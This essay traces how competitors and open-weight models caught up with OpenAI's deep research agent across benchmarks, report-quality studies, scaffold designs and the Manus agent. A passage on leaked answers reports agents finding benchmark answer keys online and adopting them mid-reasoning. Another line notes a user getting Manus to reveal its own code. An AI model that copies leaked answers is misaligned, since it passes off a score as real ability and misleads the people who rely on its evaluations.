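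Hugging Face's scaffold eventually roughly matched OpenAI's launch score. With GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it scored 62.8% on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 4.6 points below OpenAI's agent and within one standard error. That puts the lag at about six months, most of which Hugging Face spent waiting for another company to release a better model.

Matching OpenAI's agent may have taken longer on BrowseComp. Parallel, a company that sells web search to developers of agents, put GPT-5.4 in a simple scaffold with up to 25 searches and page visits per question. Using Parallel's search, it answered 51% to 53% of 100 questions correctly, about the same as the 51.5% that OpenAI's original agent scored on the whole benchmark. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, 396 days after OpenAI launched its agent, so nobody could have run this test sooner. An earlier model in another scaffold may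 well have matched OpenAI's score before then.

### Months to an open-weight match

This table uses the developers' own scores and release dates, and counts a month as 30.4 days.

| Benchmark | OpenAI's agent | Open-weight model | Date in 2025 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 67.4% | Tongyi DeepResearch, 70.9% | 16 September | 226 days, 7.4 months |
| HLE | 26.6% | Tongyi DeepResearch, 32.9% | 16 September | 226 days, 7.4 months |
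| BrowseComp | 51.5% | Kimi K2 Thinking, 60.2% | 6 November | 277 days, 9.1 months |

The BrowseComp date comes from Moonshot's launch post, which TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking with 44.9% acheivement on HLE* (2025) reproduces. By September, Tongyi DeepResearch had caught up with OpenAI on two other benchmarks but was still eight points behind on BrowseComp.

Other definitions give different dates. Zhipu published the weights of a model trained for research on 14 April, 71 days after OpenAI's launch, but gave no research score. Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher narrowly passed OpenAI on HLE on 20 June with 26.9%, a lag of 138 days, but customers could use it only as a service. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model already available when Alibaba released Tongyi, scored 29.8% on HLE in Alibaba's table, so the true HLE date may be a little earlier. If several runs per question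 are allowed, Tongyi's Heavy Mode had passed OpenAI on BrowseComp by October, with 58.3%.

The lag on BrowseComp could also be measured from a later date. OpenAI published the benchmark in April 2025, so the followers had only about seven months to work toward it.

### BrowseComp from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's BrowseComp study shows why this benchmark took the longest. Steel.dev's public ranking, *BrowseComp*, lists models' results, and Pandaily's *Kimi Releases K2 Thinking* gives the figure for humans.

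| Who answered | Web access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 9.9% |
| Human testers, within two hours | Yes | 29.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | Yes | 51.5% |

Web access raised GPT-4o's score by 1.3 points. The reasoning model o1, without web access, scored five times as high as GPT-4o did with it, presumably because o1 could work out likely answers from memory and check them against the clues. A follower with a search tool and an ordinary chatbot model therefore had almost none of what a deep research agent needed. People scored low partly because the questions were designed to be hard for them.

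OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained deep research for questions of this type. That makes 51.5% a demanding target for a general model, but in OpenAI's own tests with Python and browsing, o4-mini soon matched it and o3 came close, at 49.7%.

By late 2026 the best systems could solve nearly all of the benchmark. The table combines figures from R&D World (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Steel.dev's October ranking.

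| System | Weights | Month in 2026 | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | Closed | June | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents | Closed | July | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent | Closed | September | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, one agent | Closed | July | 90.8% |
| AREX-2 | Open | September | 84.0% |

Moonshot also reported 92.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to LLM Reference, but it is unclear whether the company has released that model's weights. Kimi K3 leads the models whose weights are certainly available. It trails GPT-6 Astra, the best single closed agent, by 0.3 points, or about four questions out of 1,266. Each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the two models are effectively level on this benchmark.

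AREX-2 is in some ways more surprising, because it has slightly fewer parameters than Tongyi DeepResearch but scored almost twice as high as Tongyi had a year earlier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained it from an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters.

Open models' lag behind closed ones also seems to have shrunk. GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on 5 March 2026, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.4% on 24 April, 50 days later. In 2025 the comparable lag was 277 days. But scores bunch together as they approach 100%, so the time taken to close a gap of a point or two near the top of a benchmark is weak evidence about the models.

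### Independent tests of whole reports

Customers buy reports, but the evidence on report quality is thinner and messier. On DeepResearch Bench, which scores reports against reference reports, Perplexity's agent scored about 83% as high as OpenAI's (0.732 versus 0.886).

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents find the papers an expert would. It gave seven products, through their ordinary interfaces, the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. The surveys cited 53 papers on average. It then measured each product's recall (the share of the experts' cited papers that it found) and precision (the share of the papers it listed that the experts had cited).

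| Product | Recall | Precision | Expert-cited papers found per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 11.1 |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% | 8.1 |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% | 6.8 |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% | 2.3 |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.7 |

The three Chinese products each found less than a quarter as many of the experts' papers as o3 did, a much bigger gap than any in the GAIA or HLE scores. Some of the gap may reflect the subject, since all 72 surveys are about one field, and a different expert would have cited partly different papers. Even these low scores may be too high, because the products came across the survey itself in 119 of 504 runs, and an agent that opened it could have copied from its reference list.

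All the agents in this test performed poorly. o3 missed almost four-fifths of the papers, and the best recall among three newer agents was 25.1%. The newer agents improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

The third study is *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, which an AI team at the phone maker OPPO published in December 2025. Seven experts rewrote the tasks from DeepResearch Bench to specify details such as the report's length, scope and format. The team also wrote 419 checklist items, three to five per task, and sorted the mistakes in about 1,000 reports into 14 types.

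For each broad group of mistakes, the team turned the number of errors *E* in 100 tasks into a score:

*S* = 100 × cos((*E* / 100) × (π / 2))

This is an odd choice, because the cosine curve is nearly flat at the top and ten errors still give a score of 98.8. Working backwards from the published scores gives the number of errors, which is easier to interpret. The last column covers mistakes in writing the report, including invented content.

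| Agent | Report score (50 = as good as the reference) | Checklist items passed | Writing errors in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 50.95 | 63.0% | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.28 | 66.6% | 87 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 46.25 | 57.5% | 71 |
| MiroFlow (open-source, English) | 42.20 | 72.2% | 90 |
| Perplexity | 41.62 | 51.6% | 80 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.06 | 67.5% | 69 |

Here Kimi did pass OpenAI, about ten months after OpenAI's launch. Its reports scored two points higher than those of OpenAI's agent but had more writing errors. Google's first place deserves the same suspicion as in DeepResearch Bench, since one of Google's models also helped edit the checklists.

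Across all the agents, more than 39% of failures came from writing problems, notably professional-sounding but unsupported content. Another 32% came from retrieval problems, such as failing to check facts or combine evidence from several sources. Agents seldom failed because they misunderstood the task.

The study's citation accuracy figure for Perplexity looks wrong. Only about 5% of its citations passed the check, against 90% in DeepResearch Bench. The OPPO team attributes low citation scores in general to harder prompts, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The test may have had trouble collecting Perplexity's citations.

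### Whether short-answer scores predict good reports

Scores on GAIA and HLE don't predict report quality well. Tongyi DeepResearch beat OpenAI's agent on both benchmarks but came last of 13 systems on report quality. Its reports contained fewer than three supported citations each, compared with 77 for OpenAI's. This fits its training, which rewarded only a correct short answer. Yet its reports met more of the checklist items than OpenAI's, so two measures of the same reports can disagree.

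The gap between newer models also varies by benchmark, though on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are practically tied on BrowseComp, at 84.3% and 84.4%. On ResearchRubrics, which grades reports, Opus 4.8 scores 73.5 and GPT-5.5 scores 64.0, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 4.8 by six points on BrowseComp but by only 0.3 on ResearchRubrics.

How far behind a company looks depends on the test. Perplexity is the clearest case because so many people have tested it against OpenAI.

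| Test | Perplexity | OpenAI | Perplexity's result as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, share of the reference's points | 73% | 89% | 83% |
| OPPO study, share of the reference's points | 71% | 86% | 83% |
| HLE | 21.1% | 26.6% | 79% |
| TaxoBench recall | 6.6% | 20.9% | 32% |
| BrowseComp | 6.0% | 51.5% | 12% |

The tests used different versions of both products, and the 6% comes from a 100-question test run by Parallel, a competitor of Perplexity. Still, the results of the two report benchmarks are consistent, as are those of the two tests that require finding obscure things. Perplexity's agent could write a decent report from what it found, but it was poor at long searches. A customer might hardly have noticed the difference in a market overview, but would have noticed it when looking for every relevant paper.

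### Why the scores mislead

Even on one benchmark, two scores often come from different tests. HLE is a simple case, because some developers leave out the questions with images. Kimi K2.5 scored 51.8% on the text questions and 39.8% on the image questions when it had tools, according to Moonshot AI. With 2,154 text questions out of 2,500, its overall score is

(2,154 × 51.8 + 346 × 39.8) / 2,500 = 50.1%

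so leaving out the images would have added 1.7 points. For Tongyi, the worst case is that it would have got every image question wrong. Its 32.9% would then fall to 32.9 × 2,154 / 2,500 = 28.3%, still above OpenAI's 26.6%. This correction isn't exact, since HLE had about 3,000 questions when OpenAI took the test, but the text-only subset alone doesn't explain Tongyi's lead.

How a scaffold manages the context window matters more. A long BrowseComp search can fill the window before the agent finds the answer, so developers have the scaffold summarise the history, drop old pages, or discard everything and start again. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Zhipu, scored 52.0% on BrowseComp in the standard setup and 67.5% with context management. The first score is about level with OpenAI's original agent, and the second is 16 points ahead of it. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model scored 69.0% with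 one method and 78.6% with another. Both pairs of scores are in Steel.dev's notes.

Extra attempts have a similar effect. LongCat-Flash-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan, scored 56.6% on BrowseComp and 73.1% in its "heavy" mode. Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 use up to ten million tokens on a question, ten times the context window of Google's first agent. These are legitimate ways to get better answers, but a follower that uses them a year later isn't running the test under the same conditions as OpenAI did.

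The search engine also affects scores. On 100 questions in Parallel's scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 40% with one company's search engine, 42% with another's and up to 53% with Parallel's own. The sample is small, and Parallel had an interest in the result. The same model scored 82.7% in OpenAI's own test.

### Answers leaked online

An agent that searches the live web can also find the benchmark itself. Moonshot blocked Hugging Face for this reason when it tested Kimi K2.5, much as OpenAI had blocked sites for GAIA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured in June how often this problem occurs. They ran agents on six sets of medical questions and looked for three kinds of leak in the logs:

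- a search result that pointed to the benchmark, such as a page on a site that hosts datasets
- a page with the text of the question but not the answer
- a page with both

Most of the work used Tongyi DeepResearch, because anyone can inspect its searches. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, it opened a page with the question and answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It answered 97.5% of these questions correctly when the question text did not also turn up separately. In one logged run, it found the answer on the homework site Chegg partway through its own reasoning and adopted it. Google's agent did no better at avoiding such pages, visiting ones with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam set, MedQA.

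Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4 percentage points. The highest figure comes from HLE, where Tongyi scored 24.8% on 149 questions but 20.8% (16 correct) on the 77 with no sign of a leak. The standard error for 77 questions is nearly five points, so the difference could be due to chance. The estimate is also valid only if leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard, and on MedQA the unleaked ones were easier. The study provides convincing evidence that leaks are common, but doesn't establish how much they raise scores.

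In OpenAI's hacking exercises, solutions found online had been worth far more than 4%.

Leaked benchmark answers probably make the followers look closer to the leader than they were. Copies of a benchmark spread over time, so a model tested in November can find more of them than one tested in February. BrowseComp's files contain a marker that helps developers keep the questions out of training data, but an agent can still find an answer through a search engine.

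### The same documents for everyone

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) dealt with most of this by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. The team gave OpenAI's o3 the BrowseComp questions and their answers and had it find pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence, and 830 of the 1,266 questions were kept. The team also added misleading pages from Google searches on related topics, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

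Every agent searches this same collection with the same tool, which returns the first 512 tokens of five documents at a time, so no agent can find a leaked answer key or benefit from a better search engine. When the researchers replaced keyword matching with a modern search tool that compares meanings, o3's score rose from 49.3% to 63.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 14.3% to 36.8%. Differences that large make it hard to trust any comparison between agents that use different search engines.

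*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later ran newer open-weight models on the same documents. The table shows the results with the better search tool beside the scores developers reported from tests on the live web.

| Model | Weights | Live web | Fixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 54.9% | 70.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | 49.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 83.4% | 64.7% |
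| Qwen 35B-A3B | Open | 61.0% (version 3.5) | 38.6% (version 3.6) |

DeepSeek's model beats GPT-5 by 28 points on the live web but loses to it by five on the fixed documents. The smaller Qwen model goes from 11 points ahead of o3 on the live web to 25 behind on the fixed documents, even though the version tested on the fixed documents is newer.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the open models. Chen's team dropped questions for which o3 couldn't find evidence, so the remaining questions may favor o3. The test doesn't use the context management that helps newer models on the web, and DeepSeek's live score comes from its highest reasoning setting. Lu and colleagues also used a different model to grade the answers. None of this seems enough to explain such a complete reversal. A good part of the open models' lead on the live web must come from the search engine, the scaffold, the amount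 of computation or the leaks, but the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

The difficulty lies in finding the evidence. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 38.1% when it had to search and 94.7% when Lu and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, so it could reason well about the evidence once it had it.

### How much of the catch-up survives

On GAIA, leaks could account for all of Tongyi's small lead over OpenAI's agent. The two were still roughly level, so a match after seven months is believable but a win isn't. Tongyi's lead on HLE holds up better. It stays ahead if we take four points off for leaks or count every image question as wrong, and falls behind, at 24.9%, only if we do both.

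Kimi K2 Thinking led on BrowseComp by 8.7 points, more than four standard errors, so it wasn't due to chance. But context management alone added 15 points to GLM-4.7's score, so the lead may owe as much to the scaffold as to the model. On the fixed documents, the first open-weight model in these two studies to equal o3 was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released about a year after o3, though an untested model may have done it sooner. Nine months is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of the lag in search ability, and a year is a cautious one.

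The evidence doesn't yet show when the followers matched OpenAI's agent at writing reports. In the OPPO study, Kimi was slightly ahead of OpenAI's agent and Tongyi was far behind. In TaxoBench, the Chinese products found only a fraction of what o3 found. The most direct test would be to have experts grade reports that Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's original agent wrote from the same documents. That test is unlikely to happen because OpenAI scheduled the original agent's removal from ChatGPT for March 2026.

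## Who led, and why copying was fast

Rival products appeared within days of OpenAI's launch. That timing is about as consistent with fast copying as with several teams building the same thing independently. People in the field have given three main accounts of what happened.

### Three accounts of the race

In the first account, frontier labs led and others copied. Latent Space took this view when it introduced Google's team as the originators of the category, and so did Buntz when he reported that Jina AI had replicated OpenAI's agent within hours. The strongest argument for this account is that, although the research loop was old, Google took the risk of testing whether ordinary users would wait five minutes for a report, and OpenAI showed what training a reasoning model on whole tasks could achieve. Rivals could then build the same thing knowing that it worked and that people wanted it.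 A member of Google's team told Latent Space that this is normal in the industry, where "good ideas get reproduced and built upon".

The second account credits start-ups and open-source projects. GPT Researcher wrote reports with citations in 2023, Stanford's STORM followed in early 2024, and You.com launched its research agent a month before Google. The labs then added stronger models and a much larger audience. Han Xiao of Jina AI, who has some sympathy with this view, pointed out that STORM had existed for a year and wrote that "sometimes a rebrand is all it takes" for an industry to embrace an old idea.

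Xiao mostly favours a third account, in which new technology made the product obvious to everyone at about the same time. He puts the turning point at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. Such models could plan a search better, and they also made users more patient. Search engineers used to treat any response slower than 200 milliseconds as a failure, but people who had waited a minute for a reasoning model to respond were willing to wait for a better answer. The other new technologies were long context windows and search services that any program could call.

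These accounts lead to different expectations about the race.

| Account | Start dates | Designs | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs led | Followers began after a lab's launch | Followers share the lab's arbitrary choices, such as names | Followers trail, especially where the lab's private training matters |
| Start-ups and open source led | Complete products existed before December 2024 | The labs' products resemble the earlier projects | The labs' launches bring only modest improvements |
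| Everyone saw it at once | Teams began before they could see a rival's product | Products are alike only where the task leaves little choice | Scores depend on the model each team could get |

### Testing the accounts

The start dates favour the third account. OpenAI began work in early 2024, and Google had a demo by August. Perplexity was chaining searches by July, and Xiao spent that summer on the report writer he later abandoned. In late 2024 the developer Martin (2025) released an open-source program that used one model call to divide a request into sections and several more to research and write them in parallel. None of the others could have copied Google's finished product, because it wasn't out yet.

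But most of them had also started before o1-preview came out, so its release can't have prompted them. OpenAI could use its reasoning models before anyone else, and Google's first version didn't use one at all. Xiao's turning point fits his own second attempt better. He created its repository on 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1 and a week before OpenAI launched its agent.

OpenAI's Josh Tobin gave a broader reason for the timing in an interview with Sequoia Capital. He recalled the AI researcher Yann LeCun comparing learning from raw data to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherries on top. Tobin said that around 2015, researchers were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. The large improvement in the underlying language model may also explain why reinforcement learning did little for WebGPT in 2021 but a great deal for OpenAI's agent three years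 later.

The first account explains February's burst of releases much better. David Zhang and Hugging Face both set out to reproduce OpenAI's agent after seeing it, and Perplexity's chief executive publicly promised a cheaper version the next day.

All these agents search, read and decide what to do next, but this is weak evidence of copying because the ReAct paper had described that loop in 2022. The shared name is better evidence, since Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all chose "Deep Research" when plenty of other names were available. However, OpenAI's agent asked questions where Google's showed a plan, and OpenAI didn't add an editable plan until 2026. OpenAI had probably designed most of its product before Google's came out. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's agent worked much like GPT Researcher or STORM, which fixed their outline or sequence of stages in advance.

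Who led on performance depends on the benchmark. H2O.ai had nearly matched OpenAI's GAIA score six weeks earlier with a rented model, which counts against the first account, but the BrowseComp results support it. *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard language models typically scored below 10% on BrowseComp and its Chinese version, while OpenAI's agent scored 51.5% and 42.9%.

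The second account is the weakest overall. Its supporters are right that the parts already existed, but a new name would not have made Xiao's failed report writer succeed. The idea was widely shared by 2024. OpenAI's clearest lead was in training a model for long searches, and Google's was in the product's form and name.

### Why the copies came so quickly

The versions that appeared within two days relied mostly on models and tools their makers could rent or download. Hugging Face used OpenAI's o1 and a text browser from Microsoft's Magentic-One. Xiao used Google's Gemini Flash and two existing search engines. If either had needed to train a model or index the web first, the work would have taken months at least.

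Renting an agent was also cheap. Perplexity let developers use its deep research agent in their own programs, and in May 2025 Willison (2025) calculated that one run cost 53 cents, with 24 cents for 48 searches, 29 cents for about 95,000 tokens of reasoning, and less than a cent for the rest. OpenAI began selling its deep research models to developers in June, so a competitor could rent the model it was competing with, as Microsoft had done since March.

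Neither Hugging Face's version nor Xiao's used DeepSeek-R1, though it often gets credit for the speed of the race. R1 mattered most to Perplexity, which could run it on its own servers, change it, and offer free reports. Perplexity already sold access to GPT-4 and Claude, so it could probably have launched something without R1, though at a higher price. In China, according to Xiao, Baidu added R1 to its search engine on 22 February and Tencent added it to WeChat's search a day later. R1 was not ideal for the job, because a developer had to interrupt its reasoning from time to time, insert the search results and tell it to continue.

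R1's longer-term effect was on training. DeepSeek had published its method as well as its model, and other researchers soon applied similar reinforcement learning to search. Zhang and colleagues list several such projects, including Search-R1, R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher. They argue that prompts and demonstrations teach a model a fixed way to search, while trial and error lets it find better ones. These projects came too late to affect the February launches, but they made it much easier for Alibaba and others to train open-weight research models within the year. Without them, Alibaba would probably have taken longer than seven months to release Tongyi DeepResearch.

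The products themselves also gave rivals clues. Google showed users the plan and each website as the agent read it, and OpenAI showed summaries of its model's reasoning. But rivals hardly needed these clues to work out the loop. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's launch, *If anyone is game for creating an agentic research scaffold*, one commenter sketched a research scaffold after five minutes' thought, called it "an obvious thing to try" and offered a $250 bounty for a working version. The commenter then found that something very similar already existed.

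The launches mainly revealed demand. Google's users were willing to wait, and developers were just as keen. Xiao's program collected 514 stars on GitHub in its first hours, according to Buntz. This demand gave companies that already had most of the parts, such as Perplexity, a good reason to finish the product quickly.

There is little evidence that people changing jobs sped up the copying. Aarush Selvan, who originated Google's agent, now works on ChatGPT's search at OpenAI, according to AI Engineer's *Aarush Selvan*. But he was still at Google when OpenAI launched its agent, so his move can't explain that launch. Tobin did bring a useful lesson to OpenAI from his start-up, where agents built from hand-drawn graphs had failed, but OpenAI was a leader, so this doesn't explain how followers copied so quickly.

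Rented models and ready-made parts therefore explain the copies that took days. Published training methods explain more of what happened over the following months.

### Scaffold or trained model

If rivals can rent the model and download most of the scaffold, it's not obvious what advantage anyone keeps. Isa Fulford of OpenAI and Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, each stress the importance of what their own company sells. Fulford favors the trained model. She told Sequoia Capital that she didn't think anyone could write a script as flexible as what a model learns through training, because the model has to react to whatever it finds on the web. Chase considers the scaffold as important as the quality of the model, according to Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*.

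Most comparisons can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the model because they change both at once. Sun (2026), in *Onyx takes first place in DeepResearch Bench*, announced that his company's open-source system had the best score on that report-writing benchmark, and argued that an agent is just a text prompt. The ranking is impressive if it's right, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from the prompts rather than the model.

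In November 2026, Vuong, Pham and colleagues published a better test in *CORE*. They ran three models in each of three scaffolds: one from Tongyi DeepResearch, one from a research project called OpenResearcher, and their own, CORE. Every combination was given the same 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the same collection of documents and the same grader.

| Model | Tongyi's scaffold | OpenResearcher's scaffold | CORE |
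|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 80.7% | 87.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 65.7% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

The best model beat the worst by 15 points when averaged over the scaffolds, and the best scaffold beat the worst by 11 points when averaged over the models. On a harder set of 232 questions about six million Wikipedia articles, these gaps were 17 and 15 points. The model mattered slightly more than the scaffold both times, but the difference depends on which models were tested. Adding a very weak one would have made the model look more important.

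Tongyi's model did worst in its own scaffold, which is surprising if training a model with particular tools makes it best at using them. The likely reason is that Tongyi's scaffold returned about 15,000 tokens of text per search, compared with about 1,700 in CORE. The model searched about 20 times per question in CORE but only five times in its own scaffold. However, Tongyi designed its scaffold for the live web and might have set it up differently for a fixed collection.

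### What a better scaffold does

CORE improves the search tool as well as the way the agent uses its context window. It first finds passages of up to 1,024 tokens with the kind of retrieval that Google's team tried to avoid, in which a single list of numbers represents the whole query. CORE then adds a second step. It gives every token its own list, and scores a passage *p* for a query *q* by

*s*(*q*, *p*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*h*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

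where *h*ᵢ represents token *i* of the query and *v*ⱼ represents token *j* of the passage. Each part of the query looks for its own best match. If someone searches for a dairy rule that applies in Europe and changed recently, a passage has to match "dairy", "Europe" and "recently" separately to score well.

CORE then applies the same formula to about 20 overlapping segments of the passage and gives the model only the best one, roughly a tenth of the text. The model can request the surrounding text. If a later search returns the same segment, CORE replaces it with a short reference.

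Vuong and colleagues added these features one at a time, always with Tongyi's model. The model answered 4.6% of the questions without any tools, 62.6% with ordinary retrieval, 70.8% with the more selective search, and 80.1% once it could also expand text and skip repeats. They never retrained the model, so a follower could make the same gains with someone else's model.

Training still makes a large difference when the scaffold stays the same. In CORE, Tongyi's model scored 80.1% and OpenResearcher's scored 62.4%, although the two models are about the same size. Both scores are for short questions about fixed documents, so they may not apply to long reports based on the live web.

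The research training may also lose its value fairly quickly. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general-purpose model, scored higher than Tongyi's model on BrowseComp-Plus in all three scaffolds, though by less than a point in OpenResearcher's. Developers now routinely train general models to search and use tools, so a specialised model has to keep improving to stay ahead.

### Whether newer models make scaffolds unnecessary

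Some developers think scaffolds will go the same way. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said "The model eats the scaffolding" in a May 2026 interview, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*. He meant that each new generation of models can do some of the work that the surrounding software used to do.

In 2024, Martin designed his program to avoid tool calls, because models made them unreliably, and to split every request into separate sections. By early 2025, models could use tools well, and these restrictions limited what the program could do. He switched to several agents that could plan for themselves, but each still wrote its own section, so the reports remained disjointed. This problem went away only after he moved all the writing to a single final step.

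The new version scored 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench, which means it earned about 77% as many points as the reference reports (0.435 / 0.565), compared with 89% for OpenAI's agent and 73% for Perplexity's. A small open-source project that had done no training of its own had passed Perplexity's commercial product and was not hopelessly behind OpenAI's.

By 2026 such a program took even less work to write. Burleigh (2026) rebuilt his custom research tool over a weekend in March as four small command-line tools and a few prompts for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which already supplied the loop.

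But the tests of CORE don't support the strong version of Kilpatrick's claim. If better models needed scaffolds less, GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, should have gained the least from a good one. On the Wikipedia questions, it gained the most, scoring 21 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, while the other two models gained 11 or 12. The gains were more alike in proportion to the models' starting scores, and 232 questions are too few for a precise comparison, but the results give no sign that GPT-5.4 needed a good scaffold less than the other models did.

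Martin removed the parts of his scaffold that made decisions for the model, such as how to divide up a question. CORE's advantage comes from finding text and keeping the context window uncluttered. A smarter model can make better decisions, but it still can't use a page that the search tool never returned. The claim that better models make scaffolding unnecessary therefore seems right about planning but, so far, mostly wrong about search and memory.

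Google doesn't act as though scaffolds are about to disappear either. Kilpatrick's colleague Tulsee Doshi told The Cognitive Revolution that Google develops its models together with its own scaffold, which makes problems easier to find and fix. Google also trains the models to work in a range of other scaffolds, since customers want to build their own. Kilpatrick added that developers now have to rewrite everything from scratch every 12 to 18 months. A scaffold can be valuable for that long without giving its owner a lasting lead.

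### Manus, an agent built on other companies' models

The pattern seen in deep research might not hold for other agents, and Manus is a good test. Butterfly Effect, a company with Chinese founders and offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus on 6 March 2025 (Cheng, 2025, *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek*). Manus could do web research and also act on what it found. When asked to analyse Tesla's shares, for example, it built an interactive dashboard and published it on the web.

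Within days, a user got Manus to output some of its own code and learned that it relied on Anthropic's Claude, 29 tools and an open-source program called Browser Use. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), co-founder Ji Yichao confirmed this and said Manus also used fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. TechNode's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen to expand AI capabilities* (2025) reports that on 11 March, Manus announced a partnership with Alibaba to make all of Manus's functions available on Chinese models.

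At his previous start-up, Ji had built his own models from scratch, and GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. The experience taught him not to train his own. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) wrote that if progress in models is a rising tide, he wanted Manus to be "the boat, not the pillar stuck to the seabed". His team could ship improvements in hours instead of the weeks that training would take, though it still had to rebuild the scaffold four times.

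Much of this work went into managing the context window over an average of about 50 tool calls. Manus keeps a to-do list and rewrites it as it works, which puts the goal back at the end of the context, where the model is less likely to lose track of it. It can drop a web page from the context as long as it keeps the address. It also leaves failed actions in the context so the model is less likely to repeat them.

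Cost was a problem too, because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. Model providers charge less for text they have just processed, but only if the beginning of the context is exactly the same as before. For Claude Sonnet, the price was $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million repeated ones. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2.55 million tokens in total, which would cost $7.65 at full price and about $1.04 with the discount. Putting the current time, to the second, at the start of the prompt would lose nearly all of that saving.

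Manus claimed to beat OpenAI's deep research at every level of GAIA, though The Decoder noticed that Manus's chart started at 30%, which exaggerated the lead. H2O.ai had already found that a good scaffold around Claude could do well on that benchmark. In real use, however, Manus drew complaints about slowness, crashes and factual errors, according to Fortune (2025), which quoted Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, calling it "a half-finished product".

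Manus partly reversed the order of the race. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agents that could operate a computer, but OpenAI didn't combine that ability with deep research in one product until 17 July, 133 days after Manus launched. OpenAI probably didn't get the idea from Manus, because in late February Tobin had already told Sequoia Capital that the ultimate agent would combine web research with using a computer. As with deep research, several teams could see what to build next. This time a start-up released it first because it could use existing models, while OpenAI trained a new one.

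A start-up could therefore lead in the product, but only with a frontier lab's model. Meta bought Manus for $2 billion in December 2025, so a company without its own frontier model could still be worth a great deal for its scaffold, team and customers. Manus had moved to Singapore by then, but the Chinese government blocked the deal on national security grounds, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. By September 2026 they were running it independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).
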